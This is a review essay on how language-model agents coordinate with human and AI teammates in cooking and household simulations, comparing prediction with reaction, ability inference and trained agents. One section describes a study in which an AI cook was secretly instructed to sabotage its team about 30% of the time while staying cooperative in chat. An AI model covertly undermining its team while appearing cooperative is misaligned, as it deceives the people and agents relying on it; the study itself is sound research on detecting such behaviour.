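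A teammate who never chops vegetables may prefer other jobs, or may be unable to chop. Tisnikar and colleagues' method tries to infer which actions she cannot do, because this stays useful when the recipe changes. It represents her abilities as a list of yes-or-no values. After each task, it samples 500 possible lists, plans how the pair would have done the task if each were true, and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. If 6 of the 40 remaining lists include the ability to deliver, the estimated probability that she can deliver is 0.15, and the agent plans to do the deliveries itself.

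In a simulated household where each job had a clear best plan, the method identified nearly all of the partner's 20 abilities within five tasks, and the partner had to correct the agent's choices much less often. In a version of Overcooked with ten abilities, it got about two wrong on average. It assigned its partner fewer jobs she could not do, but for two of the three partner types the number of corrections hardly changed. Many plans in Overcooked are equally good, so knowing what the partner can do does not reveal which one she will choose.

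The method showed the same weakness with human players. Fifteen participants played 225 episodes with restricted abilities, using an interface that showed them the agent's next action and let them overrule it. Their play rarely matched the single plan that the method computed for each list of abilities, and the method got between 46% and 75% of the abilities wrong, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing. Comparing each episode with up to 50 plans per list reduced the errors to between 27% and 39%.

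That is a large improvement on the original method, but still a weak result in absolute terms. In one group of episodes, the players could not handle any of the three vegetables. In another, they could not deliver or handle either plate. An agent that assumed these players could do everything would have been wrong about three of the ten abilities in either group, an error of 30%. The improved method's errors were 29% and 27%.

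## Whether predicting a teammate beats reacting to one

An agent that predicts its teammate's next action can work from the same evidence as one that reacts to it. To compare the two fairly, researchers can give a language model the same information twice, first asking only for its own action, then asking it to predict the teammate's next action before choosing its own. ProAgent's 20-point gain from prediction came from a test like this, but the test used only one small kitchen.

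A prediction based only on the model's prompt adds no information about the teammate beyond what the prompt already contains. A planner that made perfect use of the prompt would therefore gain nothing from writing a prediction down. Language models are imperfect planners, so writing one down might help by making them consider evidence they would otherwise ignore. It might also hurt if they then treat the guess as a fact.

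### Household tasks with and without prediction

Szlatincsán and colleagues made this comparison on 1,000 tasks from PARTNR, a benchmark of household jobs such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. A robot and a simulated human share a home with several rooms. They have separate planners that run on the same language model, and they cannot send each other messages. Both know the rooms and furniture from the start but have to find the objects. Only the simulated human can clean, fill or pour things, or switch them on or off.

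The researchers turned three features on and off independently:

- **Partner's state:** when the agents are in the same room, each receives a description of what the other is visibly doing, such as walking or picking up an apple, and learns what the other can currently see.
- **Object knowledge:** when the agents are in the same room, they pool what they know about the objects, with no label to show who found out what.
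- **Prediction:** the model reasons about both agents, names the partner's next action, and then chooses its own.

They ran all eight combinations with four language models. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the pair met every requirement, first without prediction and then with it.

| Shared information | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
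| Neither | 60.9 → 55.0 | 76.0 → 72.9 | 80.4 → 76.0 | 82.3 → 75.2 |
| Object knowledge | 54.3 → 56.2 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
| Partner's state | 58.8 → 56.6 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Both | 62.3 → 57.2 | 77.5 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons, and the average change was a loss of 3.9 points. It also made episodes longer in 12. Each combination ran only once, and the standard error of a difference is about two points, so any single comparison is weak evidence. But if prediction made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur only about once in 2,000 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because it assumes the 16 comparisons are independent, when they share the same tasks and models.

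Without prediction, seeing the partner's state reduced unnecessary rearrangements for every model, from 38% to 28% of all actions for DeepSeek and from 44% to 33% for Gemini. Sharing object knowledge shortened episodes by about a quarter for these two models. Szlatincsán and colleagues conclude that the gains came from reacting to shared context, chiefly the partner's state, and that explicit prediction did not reliably add to them. The gains were mostly in efficiency. Seeing the partner's state alone changed the success rate by at most about two points in either direction, although it added eight points for the smaller Llama model when the agents already shared object knowledge.

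To check whether the agents predicted badly only because so much was hidden from them, the researchers let the two Llama models see every object and, in half of these runs, the partner's state at all times. Prediction still lowered the success rate in all four comparisons. The smaller model's rate fell by 6.2 and 2.3 points. The larger model's fell by 1.6 and 0.6 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

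### Why prediction may have hurt

Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that the agents committed too early. An agent that predicts its partner will take the cup may move on to the plates without checking whether she did. With prediction, the agents made fewer unnecessary rearrangements in 11 of the 16 comparisons, which fits this explanation because agents that leave work to each other duplicate less of it. DeepSeek's results also fit, since the loss in success shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4 as its robot's predictions became more accurate, from 28% to 49%. The Llama models showed no such pattern.

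The prompt may be part of the problem. The version with prediction is longer and lists the partner's possible actions as well as the agent's own. The model also has to fit its reasoning about both agents, its prediction and its own action into 250 tokens, the same limit as in the version without prediction. Like ProAgent's test, this one therefore doesn't separate the effect of predicting from the effect of the extra writing.

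The experiment also can't show how an agent that predicts would do with a partner that only reacts, because either both agents predicted or neither did.

### Why accurate predictions do not prove theory of mind

Lenient scoring accepts the partner's current or next action, so an agent gets credit for recognising what she is already doing. Strict scoring accepts only the next action, and it lowered accuracy in predicting the action type by more than a third.

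The difference is clearest for the larger Llama model when it could see every object. Telling its robot what the partner was doing raised lenient accuracy from 57.0% to 65.6%, but strict accuracy stayed at about 44%. The extra information helped the robot identify the partner's current action but not predict the next one. Even in the best case, the models correctly predicted the partner's next type of action less than half the time.

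A correct forecast also would not show that an agent attributes beliefs or goals to its partner, because the agent can often guess the partner's next action from what the task still needs or by working out what it would do itself. Szlatincsán and colleagues did not ask the agents about their partner's beliefs, and they describe next-action prediction as a test of behaviour only.

How often a model mentions its partner may not show how well it predicts her. Without instructions to predict, the robot's planner mentioned her in 10% of decisions with the weakest model and 39% with the strongest, so more successful models mentioned her more often. When the prompt required a prediction, mentions rose to between 55% and 100% while success fell. Those mentions mostly showed that the model was following instructions. DeepSeek mentioned its partner almost every time, yet with no shared information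 its robot predicted her less accurately than the smallest Llama model's did.

### When both agents expect the other to switch

Prediction can also fail because the partner is predicting too. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a game in which two agents repeatedly choose A or B. Each agent earns 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

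The researchers classify agents by how deeply they reason about each other. A depth-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment and responds to its partner's last choice. A depth-1 agent assumes its partner is at depth 0, predicts the partner's next choice and responds to that prediction. A depth-2 agent assumes its partner is at depth 1.

Suppose two depth-1 agents have both just chosen A.

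| Round | What each agent expects | What each agent does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | Chooses A | Both chose A: 0 points |
| 1 | "We failed, so my partner will switch to B" | Stays with A | Both chose A: 0 points |
| 2 | "We failed again, so my partner will switch to B" | Stays with A | Both chose A: 0 points |
| 3 | The same | Stays with A | Both chose A: 0 points |

Each agent's plan makes sense given its prediction, but both predictions are wrong every time. Two depth-0 agents fail in the opposite way. Each sees that the other chose A and switches to B, then both switch back. If a depth-0 agent is paired with a depth-1 agent, the depth-0 agent switches, the depth-1 agent stays, and they succeed from then on. A depth-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches, just as a depth-0 agent would.

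Mu and colleagues ran each of these pairings 30 times with Llama 3.3 70B. They also used a version of Cramped Room that they had made fully symmetric, where a pair that had not finished the soup task within 100 steps scored 100.

| Depths of the two agents | Points in 15 rounds (maximum 75) | Steps needed in the kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 84 |
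| 0 and 2 | 0 | 95–99 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 49–51 |

Depth 0 is a form of reacting and depth 1 is a form of predicting. In these tests, neither is better in itself, because a pair of agents succeeds only when one reacts and the other predicts. The symmetric kitchen exaggerates the problem, because in most kitchens one cook is closer to the onions or already holding a dish, and that difference can decide who does what.

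### Estimating how deeply the partner reasons

Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent doesn't know its partner's depth, so it imagines three partners, one at each depth, and has each of them predict the real partner's next action. It then checks which predictions come true. The researchers tried two ways of using this record. The first, *Follow-the-Leader*, always trusts the depth that has made the fewest mistakes. The second, *Hedge*, gives each depth k a weight w and updates it after every action:

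w_k ← w_k · e^(−ℓ_k)

Here ℓ_k is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. Hedge then picks a depth at random, each with probability proportional to its weight.

In the two-option game, the three depths start with equal weights. If the partner switches after a failure, depths 0 and 2 predicted correctly and depth 1 did not. Depth 1's weight falls to 0.37 times that of each other depth, so the probabilities become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. Once the agents have chosen differently, all three depths predict that the partner will repeat her choice, and the pair stays coordinated. These rules give an expected score of about 73 points with a depth-0 partner and 70 with a depth-1 partner, and Mu and colleagues measured 72.8 and 70.0.

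Follow-the-Leader did slightly better with partners of fixed depth, losing at most one round, but it scored 0 with a copy of itself. Both copies first assume that the partner is at depth 0, so both expect a switch and stay. After that failure, depth 1 has the best record, so both expect the partner to stay, and both switch and fail again. All three depths then have one mistake each, and the cycle starts over. Choosing different depths is the same problem as choosing different letters, and two identical agents cannot solve it by following the same fixed rule. Hedge chooses randomly, so two copies of it can make different choices, and they averaged 68 points.

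In the symmetric kitchen, both versions needed between 44 and 58 steps, whatever their partner's depth. With a mix of partners, including a rule-based cook and an agent trained by PBT, the adaptive agents needed 48 and 49 steps on average, compared with 56 for the best fixed-depth agent. But the PBT agent also needed only 49, so estimating the partner's depth gave no real advantage over ordinary training.

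Matching depths matters less when more combinations work. In a game with three options, where any two different choices succeed, mismatched pairs scored between 35 and 66 points. But the researchers also raised the model's temperature, which makes its choices more random, so either change could explain the improvement.

### When waiting is expensive

A simple calculation shows when an agent should act on a prediction. Suppose a correct prediction saves G steps compared with waiting to see, a wrong one costs L steps, and the agent is right with probability p. Acting on the prediction pays on average if

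pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (G + L)

The best strict accuracy in the household tasks was about 35% when much was hidden. At that rate, a correct prediction has to save almost twice as much as a wrong one wastes for predicting to be worthwhile. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) states the same idea more generally, saying that a helpful robot should choose the plan with the highest expected gain in value, minus its cost, over the future it anticipates.

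Waiting is harmful when food burns or an order expires, because reacting afterwards cannot undo the loss. But waiting can be better before a step that cannot be undone. A cook who wrongly predicts that her teammate is making onion soup and adds an onion to the tomatoes cannot take it out again. The robot in *ProVox* (2025) reduces this risk by proposing its next step to the user, for example by asking whether to pack the sweets next, so a wrong guess wastes little more than the time taken to ask.

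*Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) tests a language-model agent under time pressure, in a real-time version of Overcooked in which beef can burn and orders expire. Simple code keeps the chef moving while a language model infers the partner's habits in the background. With scripted partners, adding this inference raised the average score across 17 models from 44.2 to 46.6, but only 10 of the models improved. With 68 people, the average rose from 103 to 112 in one kitchen and from 152 to 161 in the other. Both results favour inference, but each gain is about the size of its statistical uncertainty. Inferring general tendencies, as this agent did, is also easier than predicting a partner's next action.

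Some evidence suggests that prompting alone can help. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that instructions to reason about the other players brought language models closer to the best joint outcome in a set of economic games. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting had no effect, so the improvement can't be due only to the models writing more. But in some of these games, players can gain by letting others contribute, and the instructions may have made the models more willing to cooperate without making them better at anticipating the other players.

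### Learning to predict

In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a perfect prediction would help. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, its partner's true next action and intention in three Overcooked kitchens, and compared this with several ways of having the model infer them.

| Agent | Correct answers about the partner's next action | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
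| Untrained model | 55.3% | 94.7 |
| Prompted to reason about its partner | 56.3% | 96.4 |
| Trained to write a summary of its partner's reasoning | 61.3% | 97.6 |
| Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent | 60.0% | 98.9 |
| ToM2Vec | 64.0% | 106.7 |
| Given the true next action and intention | | 117.7 |

Knowing the partner's plans raised the score by 23 points, slightly more than one soup earns. Prompting achieved less than 2 points of that gain, while ToM2Vec achieved 12.

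ToM2Vec learns from games between two copies of the same model. The partner's written reasoning passes through the network as lists of numbers, and the method selects ten of these lists, z₁ to z₁₀, as a summary. The agent sees only its own side of the game and learns to produce ten matching lists, ẑ₁ to ẑ₁₀, by minimising

1 − (1/10) Σₖ cos(ẑₖ, zₖ)

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. During a game, the agent produces its ten lists first, then reasons and acts with them in its context. Sivakumaran and colleagues argue that such lists can represent several possible plans at once, whereas a written prediction tends to describe only one. The weak result for written summaries supports this argument. However, the comparison does not include an agent trained to produce ten lists about something other than its partner, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

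Training teaches a model something new about its partners because it compares each prediction with what the partner actually thought or did, whereas prompting for a prediction only makes the model rework information it already has.

Predicting a teammate can also help agents without a language model. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained agents for Burrito kitchens where each cook sees only a small area around itself. A separate memory learned to predict the partner's location and future actions, and the policy used that memory to choose the agent's action. In the Open kitchen, the agent scored 182 without either prediction, 213 with location alone, 211 with actions alone and 249 with both. When the researchers blocked the memory's signal to the policy, the score dropped most with the partners that spent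 the most time out of view, as expected if the agent was using its predictions to fill in what it could not see.

Learning to predict the next state also improved CECP's cooperation, but this kind of training does not reliably help. When Jing and colleagues trained their in-context agents to predict the next observation, the agents became only slightly steadier in familiar settings and still failed in new kitchens.

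An agent can hold a correct belief about its teammate and still fail to act on it, which is the belief-action gap. In one test of reasoning about a partner's knowledge, *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026) reports that no method that put beliefs into the prompt got more than 20% of decisions right. When code used the same beliefs to search for good actions and let the model choose only from a ranked shortlist, accuracy reached 100%.

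### The features that should decide

| Feature of the task | When it favours prediction | Who varied it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How predictable the partner is | The next action is clear before it begins | Szlatincsán and colleagues changed what the agents could see; Sivakumaran and colleagues supplied the true next action |
| Whether the partner is in view | She is often out of sight, and the agent has learned how partners behave | Yang and colleagues compared partners by how often they were hidden |
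| How the partner reasons | She reacts to the agent and does not try to predict it | Mu and colleagues paired agents of different depths |
| How many joint plans work | Few do, and nothing in the situation assigns the roles | Mu and colleagues added a third option, but changed the temperature too |
| What waiting costs | Food burns or an order expires | None of them; *Leveraging Dual Process Theory* had deadlines but did not compare stricter and looser ones |
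| What a wrong guess costs | The agent can easily undo its action | None of them |

The last two rows correspond to G and L in the calculation above, so the experiments leave out much of what should determine whether prediction beats reaction. Late reactions also do little harm in the household tasks, which provide the clearest evidence against prompted prediction. An agent can usually move a misplaced cup again, and a pair can take up to 20,000 simulator steps without lowering its success rate. Researchers could test both effects directly in a kitchen game by changing how soon the soup burns and whether a cook can take an ingredient back out of the pot, while keeping the partner and the prompt the same.

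## How language-model agents fare with unfamiliar teammates

ProAgent ran on a model from early 2023, and its partners all had fixed policies. Researchers have since tested stronger models in similar kitchen simulations with teammates that are harder to work with, including some that wait to see what the agent does and some that can do only part of the job.

### Earlier benchmarks with unseen partners

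*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) had four language models play four cooperative games, including Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. As in ProAgent, the models chose named actions and ordinary code turned these into moves. The results below come from the version published in 2025.

Each model first played with a copy of itself. Averaged over the five original kitchens, GPT-3.5 scored 48 points and GPT-4-turbo 183. GPT-3.5's score is surprisingly low, given that ProAgent averaged 154 with an earlier version of the same model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since ProAgent played with trained partners, some of which could make plenty of soup alone. But a gap of over 100 points suggests that the prompt and the code around a model also matter a lot.

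Next they paired GPT-4-turbo with Carroll and colleagues' human proxies. Each cell in the table gives the scores from the two starting positions.

| Kitchen | GPT-4-turbo | Agent trained with a model of human play | HSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 160, 160 | 156, 164 | |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 180, 200 | 73, 179 | 300, 217 |
| Coordination Ring | 160, 140 | 126, 130 | 160, 161 |
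| Forced Coordination | 120, 80 | 59, 77 | |
| Counter Circuit | 140, 100 | 70, 58 | 107, 107 |

GPT-4-turbo averaged 144 points, and the agent trained with a model of human play averaged 109. But in the three kitchens with results for HSP, HSP averaged 175 and GPT-4-turbo averaged 153. Each GPT-4-turbo score comes from a single game, so a difference of one soup, or 20 points, is weak evidence that one agent is better. The results support the claim that a language model can work with an unfamiliar partner, but not that it does so better than the best trained agents.

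In Hanabi, GPT-4-turbo coped better with unfamiliar teammates than a trained agent called SAD, but it was a much weaker player when paired with itself. SAD averaged 23.7 out of 25 with a copy of itself, but only 11.3 and 8.0 with two unfamiliar agents. GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.7 with itself, and 15.0 and 12.0 with the same two agents. Changing partners did it little harm because it had no private conventions that a new partner would fail to understand. Each average comes from three games.

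In Hanabi, a hint is useful only if the player works out why their partner gave it. Agashe and colleagues therefore had the model interpret its partner's actions before choosing its own. When the model played with a copy of itself, it scored 13.3 with this step and 10.3 without it. They left the step out in Overcooked because it was slow and expensive and helped only marginally. This fits the weak results for prompted prediction in kitchens and household tasks, where an agent can usually see what needs doing.

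### Asking a teammate for the right thing

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made teamwork compulsory by putting two language-model cooks in separate halves of a kitchen with different equipment and giving only one of them the recipe. That cook had to ask the other for ingredients and explain what to do with them. The benchmark has 30 tasks at six levels, and each level requires more joint actions than the last. The cooks had one and a half times the shortest possible time to finish each task. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by pairs running on the same model.

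| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 86 | 68 | 34 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88 | 76 | 56 | 22 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten people who tried the same tasks did almost perfectly at every level. Most of the larger models were better at carrying out a request than at making the right one. They also did well on the first joint action but worse on later ones. When Sun and colleagues moved a troublesome step to the start of a recipe, the models handled it much better, so they had probably been losing track of their progress.

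These pairs show that in early 2025, language models were better at following a teammate than at taking the initiative. Both cooks ran on the same model, so the pairs don't test cooperation with strangers.

### What newer models still find hard

*DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models in 20 kitchens. The models were told in text what the recipes and orders were and what the other cook was doing, but had to work out from a picture where the equipment was and what the pots contained. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 35% of the orders. A scripted cook given the location of everything completed 21%, so these kitchens are hard even without having to interpret a picture.

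One model controlled both cooks in this test, and the game paused while it generated each answer, so the failures can't be due to an unfamiliar partner or slow answers. The models also ran at a low reasoning setting and might have done better at a higher one. ProAgent avoids much of this difficulty because its code describes the kitchen in text and finds the way to each object. Good results with that help don't show that the same model could cook in an unfamiliar kitchen from what it sees.

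### GPT-6.1 with partners that adapt

Biswas and colleagues made the most direct recent comparison of a language model with agents trained to work with unfamiliar teammates. They ran ProAgent with GPT-6.1 in NestRL's two salad kitchens. Every adaptive partner could make all three salads in the first kitchen, but only two of the six in the second.

This version of ProAgent had more help than the original in its main experiments. Its prompt included a map of the kitchen and a list of the objects within reach, and it also received a summary of what both cooks had done in earlier episodes together. It could wait, and it had to predict its partner's intention before planning. A path-finding program again controlled its movement.

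With scripted partners that always made the same salad, ProAgent succeeded in every episode in both kitchens. The table gives its success rates with adaptive partners, over rounds of five episodes.

| What the partner can make | ProAgent: first episode | ProAgent: fifth episode | ProAgent: average | NestRL: average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three salads | 87% | 92% | 89% | 82% |
| Two of six salads | 16% | 46% | 33% | 77% |

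The adaptive partners wait for their teammate to choose a salad and then follow if they can. In the first kitchen, any choice can work. In the second, the partner cannot make two thirds of the salads the agent could choose. If the agent picks one of these, it has to notice that no help is coming and try something else.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Biswas and colleagues measured how often their trained agents chose a salad first but did not report this for ProAgent.

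#### How much a simple search would achieve

Suppose an agent picks one of the six salads at random in the first episode. If it fails, it tries a different salad next time, and once it succeeds, it keeps making the same one. If the partner helps whenever she can, the chance that the agent has found a workable salad by episode k is

1 − C(4, k) / C(6, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This gives success rates of 33%, 60%, 80%, 93% and 100% over the five episodes, or 73% on average. The agent needs no theory about its partner and doesn't even need to know which salads go together. It only has to remember what failed.

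Real episodes would go less smoothly, because a pair can fail with a workable salad and the agent would then wrongly rule it out. Still, ProAgent's average of 33% is far below this figure, while NestRL's 77% is slightly above it. ProAgent had the records it needed for such a search and improved over the five episodes, so it made some use of them, but not enough to reach this figure.

ProAgent's first-episode rate is also only half the 33% that picking one salad at random would give, so choosing the wrong salad can't be the whole problem. ProAgent may have switched salads too often, or put an ingredient on the shared plate before its partner could respond. In 97.5% of the episodes in which NestRL put an ingredient on the plate, it did so only after its partner had handled an ingredient that she could use.

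#### Whether the comparison is fair

Before the tests in the second kitchen, NestRL trained with 30 adaptive partners, ten for each pair of salads a partner could make. The 30 test partners came from the same training process and had the same three sets of abilities. NestRL could therefore learn in advance which two salads each kind of partner can make.

However, Biswas and colleagues chose the practice and test partners so that agents from one group cooperated poorly with agents from the other. NestRL still had to cope with unfamiliar habits, although it had practiced with partners across the same range of abilities.

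ProAgent again had the advantage of ready-made skills. When the researchers asked language models for single moves, the models often failed even at jobs that one cook can do alone. Each episode was also limited by the number of steps in the game, not by how long the model took to respond.

In the second kitchen, ProAgent is better compared with the trained agents that had practised only with scripts, because they also lacked experience with partners of limited ability. Those agents succeeded in 28% to 41% of episodes, about the same as ProAgent. In the first kitchen, ProAgent did much better than all of them. Only trained agents that had practised with adaptive partners matched it, and the best of those reached 92%.

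Using GPT-6.1 could thus substitute for practice with adaptive partners when those partners were able to follow its lead, but not when it had to discover their limits. The published description of ProAgent's prompt mentions no warning that partners might be unable to make some salads. A further test that added this warning, with advice to try a different salad after each failure, would show whether the model is unable to search for a salad its partner can make or only needed to be told to do so.

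### When a teammate works against the team

An unfamiliar teammate who behaves oddly may have a different convention, lack some ability, or be unreliable. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) studied whether language-model teams can recover from an unreliable member. Four cooks, all GPT-5.4-mini agents, made soup for 180 seconds while talking in a shared chat. In some teams, one cook had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time while remaining cooperative in conversation.

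This cook had three versions. The first promised to do one job and then did another, the second took over other cooks' jobs, and the third left half-finished ingredients on inconvenient tables. The table gives results from 90 episodes with each version. A team counted as having noticed a problem when a member other than this cook first mentioned it in the chat.

| Misbehaviour | Actions before the team noticed | Episodes in which a teammate named the cook | Episodes in which one message named the cook and described the problem | Soups |
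| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broke promises | 47 | 90% | 61% | 6.0 |
| Took over others' jobs | 42 | 88% | 54% | 6.3 |
| Misplaced ingredients | 77 | 97% | 31% | 4.7 |

Teams without a misbehaving cook made 7.4 soups on average. The cook that misplaced ingredients did the most damage, even though the other cooks named it most often. They could see that the tomatoes were missing, but the mistake had happened several steps earlier in another part of the kitchen. They often repeated the same request without working out why it had failed.

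Heo and colleagues find that teams recovered best when a single message both identified the misbehaving cook and explained what was wrong. Nothing in the chat changed that cook's actions, so the others had to work around it. When the misbehaving cook was one that broke its promises, nearly half of the corrective messages announced that the sender would do the job instead.

The high naming rates are weak evidence that the teams understood who was at fault. The prompt told the cooks to address a particular player by name whenever they raised a problem, and the misbehaving cook was always Player 2, whose job was to bring tomatoes. A team with a reliable Player 2 would also have asked it for tomatoes. The researchers coded messages only from teams with a misbehaving cook, so there is no rate of false accusations for comparison.

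A stricter prompt instructed the cooks to identify who was causing each problem and speak to that player directly. In teams where everyone was already cooperating, this lowered output from 8.0 soups to 5.0. Judging by the chat logs, the cooks seem to have blamed teammates for ordinary delays. Each complaint then interrupted both the speaker and the cook who had to answer.

The stricter prompt seemed to help with the cook that misplaced ingredients, raising output from 2.7 soups to 4.8. But in the table, teams with the ordinary prompt averaged 4.7 soups, so by that comparison there was almost no improvement. The apparent benefit may therefore depend on which episodes the researchers compared. The evidence that the stricter prompt harmed sound teams is stronger, since 5.0 soups is also well below the 7.4 that such teams made in the larger set of episodes.

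Unfamiliar partners make this trade-off worse. Even cooperative cooks in the Player 2 role broke the researchers' rules for good teamwork in 6.5% of the steps checked. A stranger with different conventions would probably break the rules more often without meaning any harm, and an agent that is quick to blame would waste time on that partner.

### People as teammates

Human teammates won't wait while an agent thinks, a constraint that most of these experiments leave out. In the version of the salad game that people played with NestRL, an episode lasted 40 seconds. A chef needs about five skills to prepare one ingredient and serve the salad: picking up the ingredient, chopping it, putting it on the plate, picking up the plate and delivering it. If a language model took three seconds to choose each skill, the chef would stand still for 15 of the 40 seconds.

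More deliberation can make an agent a worse teammate. Heo and colleagues found that the full GPT-5.4 model made slightly fewer soups than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, both in teams where every cook behaved properly (6.9 against 7.4) and in teams with each kind of misbehaving cook. Judging by their logs, the larger model appears to have spent more of its limited turns deliberating in the chat.

The Hierarchical Language Agent, which Liu, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this problem by dividing the work between reasoning and generating actions. According to Biswas and colleagues, it reasons about a person's intentions and conversation, and generates actions fast enough to play with people in real time. The person can also tell the agent what she wants, so it has to guess much less than ProAgent does.

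The dual-process agent described in the last section divides the work in a similar way, and its test with people gave no clear evidence that inferring their habits helped. Biswas and colleagues left GPT-6.1 out of their study with people, so its 89% success rate applies only to simulated partners that had learned to wait for a teammate to lead. People may be less patient or may want to make a different salad.

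#### Moving the language model out of the game

Another way to avoid delays is to use the language model only before the game. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree*, Zhang and colleagues have a model write two connected sets of if-then rules. The first predicts what the partner will do, and the second chooses the agent's action from that prediction and the state of the kitchen. The method turns the rules into code and tests them with a partner. The language model then reads a record of the game, identifies a rule that caused trouble and proposes a replacement. The method keeps the new version if it scores at least as well as the old one.

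The finished agent is proactive, like ProAgent with its full prompt, but it doesn't need a language model during play. Zhang and colleagues report 77.7% fewer language-model queries, 97.1% less delay, and a reward 35.4% above the average of the other methods, though that average includes weak self-play agents. With unfamiliar AI partners, the rule-based agent averaged 154 points, 8% more than ProAgent's 142. It did better in all five kitchens and from both starting positions.

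The improvement shows that an agent can keep some of a language model's knowledge of teamwork without making its partner wait. It isn't evidence that the predictions themselves help, because the method also refines its rules through practice, which ProAgent doesn't get. The finished rules apply only to the kinds of situation they describe, so they may not cover a partner with unusual limits.

### What a new partner or a new kitchen costs

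Language-model agents can be used with a new partner without training, but they have other drawbacks. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what has changed.

| Kind of agent | New partner | New kitchen | During play | What people supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with partners in one kitchen, such as FCP or NestRL | No extra training if she resembles the practice partners; otherwise new practice partners and more training | Usually new practice partners and more training | A small network chooses each move | A simulator and rewards; for NestRL, also a script for each recipe |
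| Trained across many kitchens, such as CEC or CECP | No extra training if the agent's habits suit her | No extra training if it resembles the generated kitchens | A small network chooses each move | A simulator, rewards and a generator of kitchens |
| Language model that chooses each skill, such as ProAgent | No training, but perhaps several poor episodes while it learns her limits | No training if the same skills still work | At least one model call for each new plan | A description of the task, skills, rules and path-finding code |
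| Rules written by a language model | No calls if the rules cover her behaviour; otherwise another round of revision | Probably another round of practice and revision | Ordinary code chooses each action | A simulator, a practice partner, a task description and code for the skills |

Most of the work for a trained agent comes before its first game. In the second salad kitchen, the researchers had to write six scripts and train 30 practice partners before they could train NestRL itself. Once trained, NestRL could play with any number of similar partners with almost no extra work. Some of the preparation might have to be repeated for a partner with abilities outside the three sets it had practised with.

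A language-model agent takes little work to prepare for another partner, but it needs more computation in every game. Making ten soups in Overcooked takes at least 90 interactions, and nearly every ProAgent skill ends with one. If ProAgent does half of the work, it needs about 45 decisions per episode, plus extra calls when a plan fails. With prompts of about 2,000 tokens, as in *Collab-Overcooked*, the model would read about 90,000 tokens over 45 calls. That matters little for a few games with many different partners, but it adds up if the agent works in the same kitchen all day.

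ProAgent's poor early episodes in the second salad kitchen are also a drawback. A team that can practise safely may accept them to avoid training. If the first attempt matters, as it does in zero-shot coordination, NestRL's preparation is much more valuable.

ProAgent handles a new kitchen well if the tasks stay the same, because its code can describe a different layout and find new routes. A new task is harder, because people have to write new skills and code for it. Agashe and colleagues also note that people must prepare the game description carefully for the model, even when they can take the rules from a manual.

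Models may need fewer written instructions as they improve. Jiao and colleagues cut their instructions from about 3,600 words to 440 but kept the same pictures. Three of the five models scored nearly as well as before, and the other two did worse. With the shorter prompt, the models still relied on code to walk to the chosen place and perform the action, so better models have so far reduced the need for explanations more than for hand-built skills.
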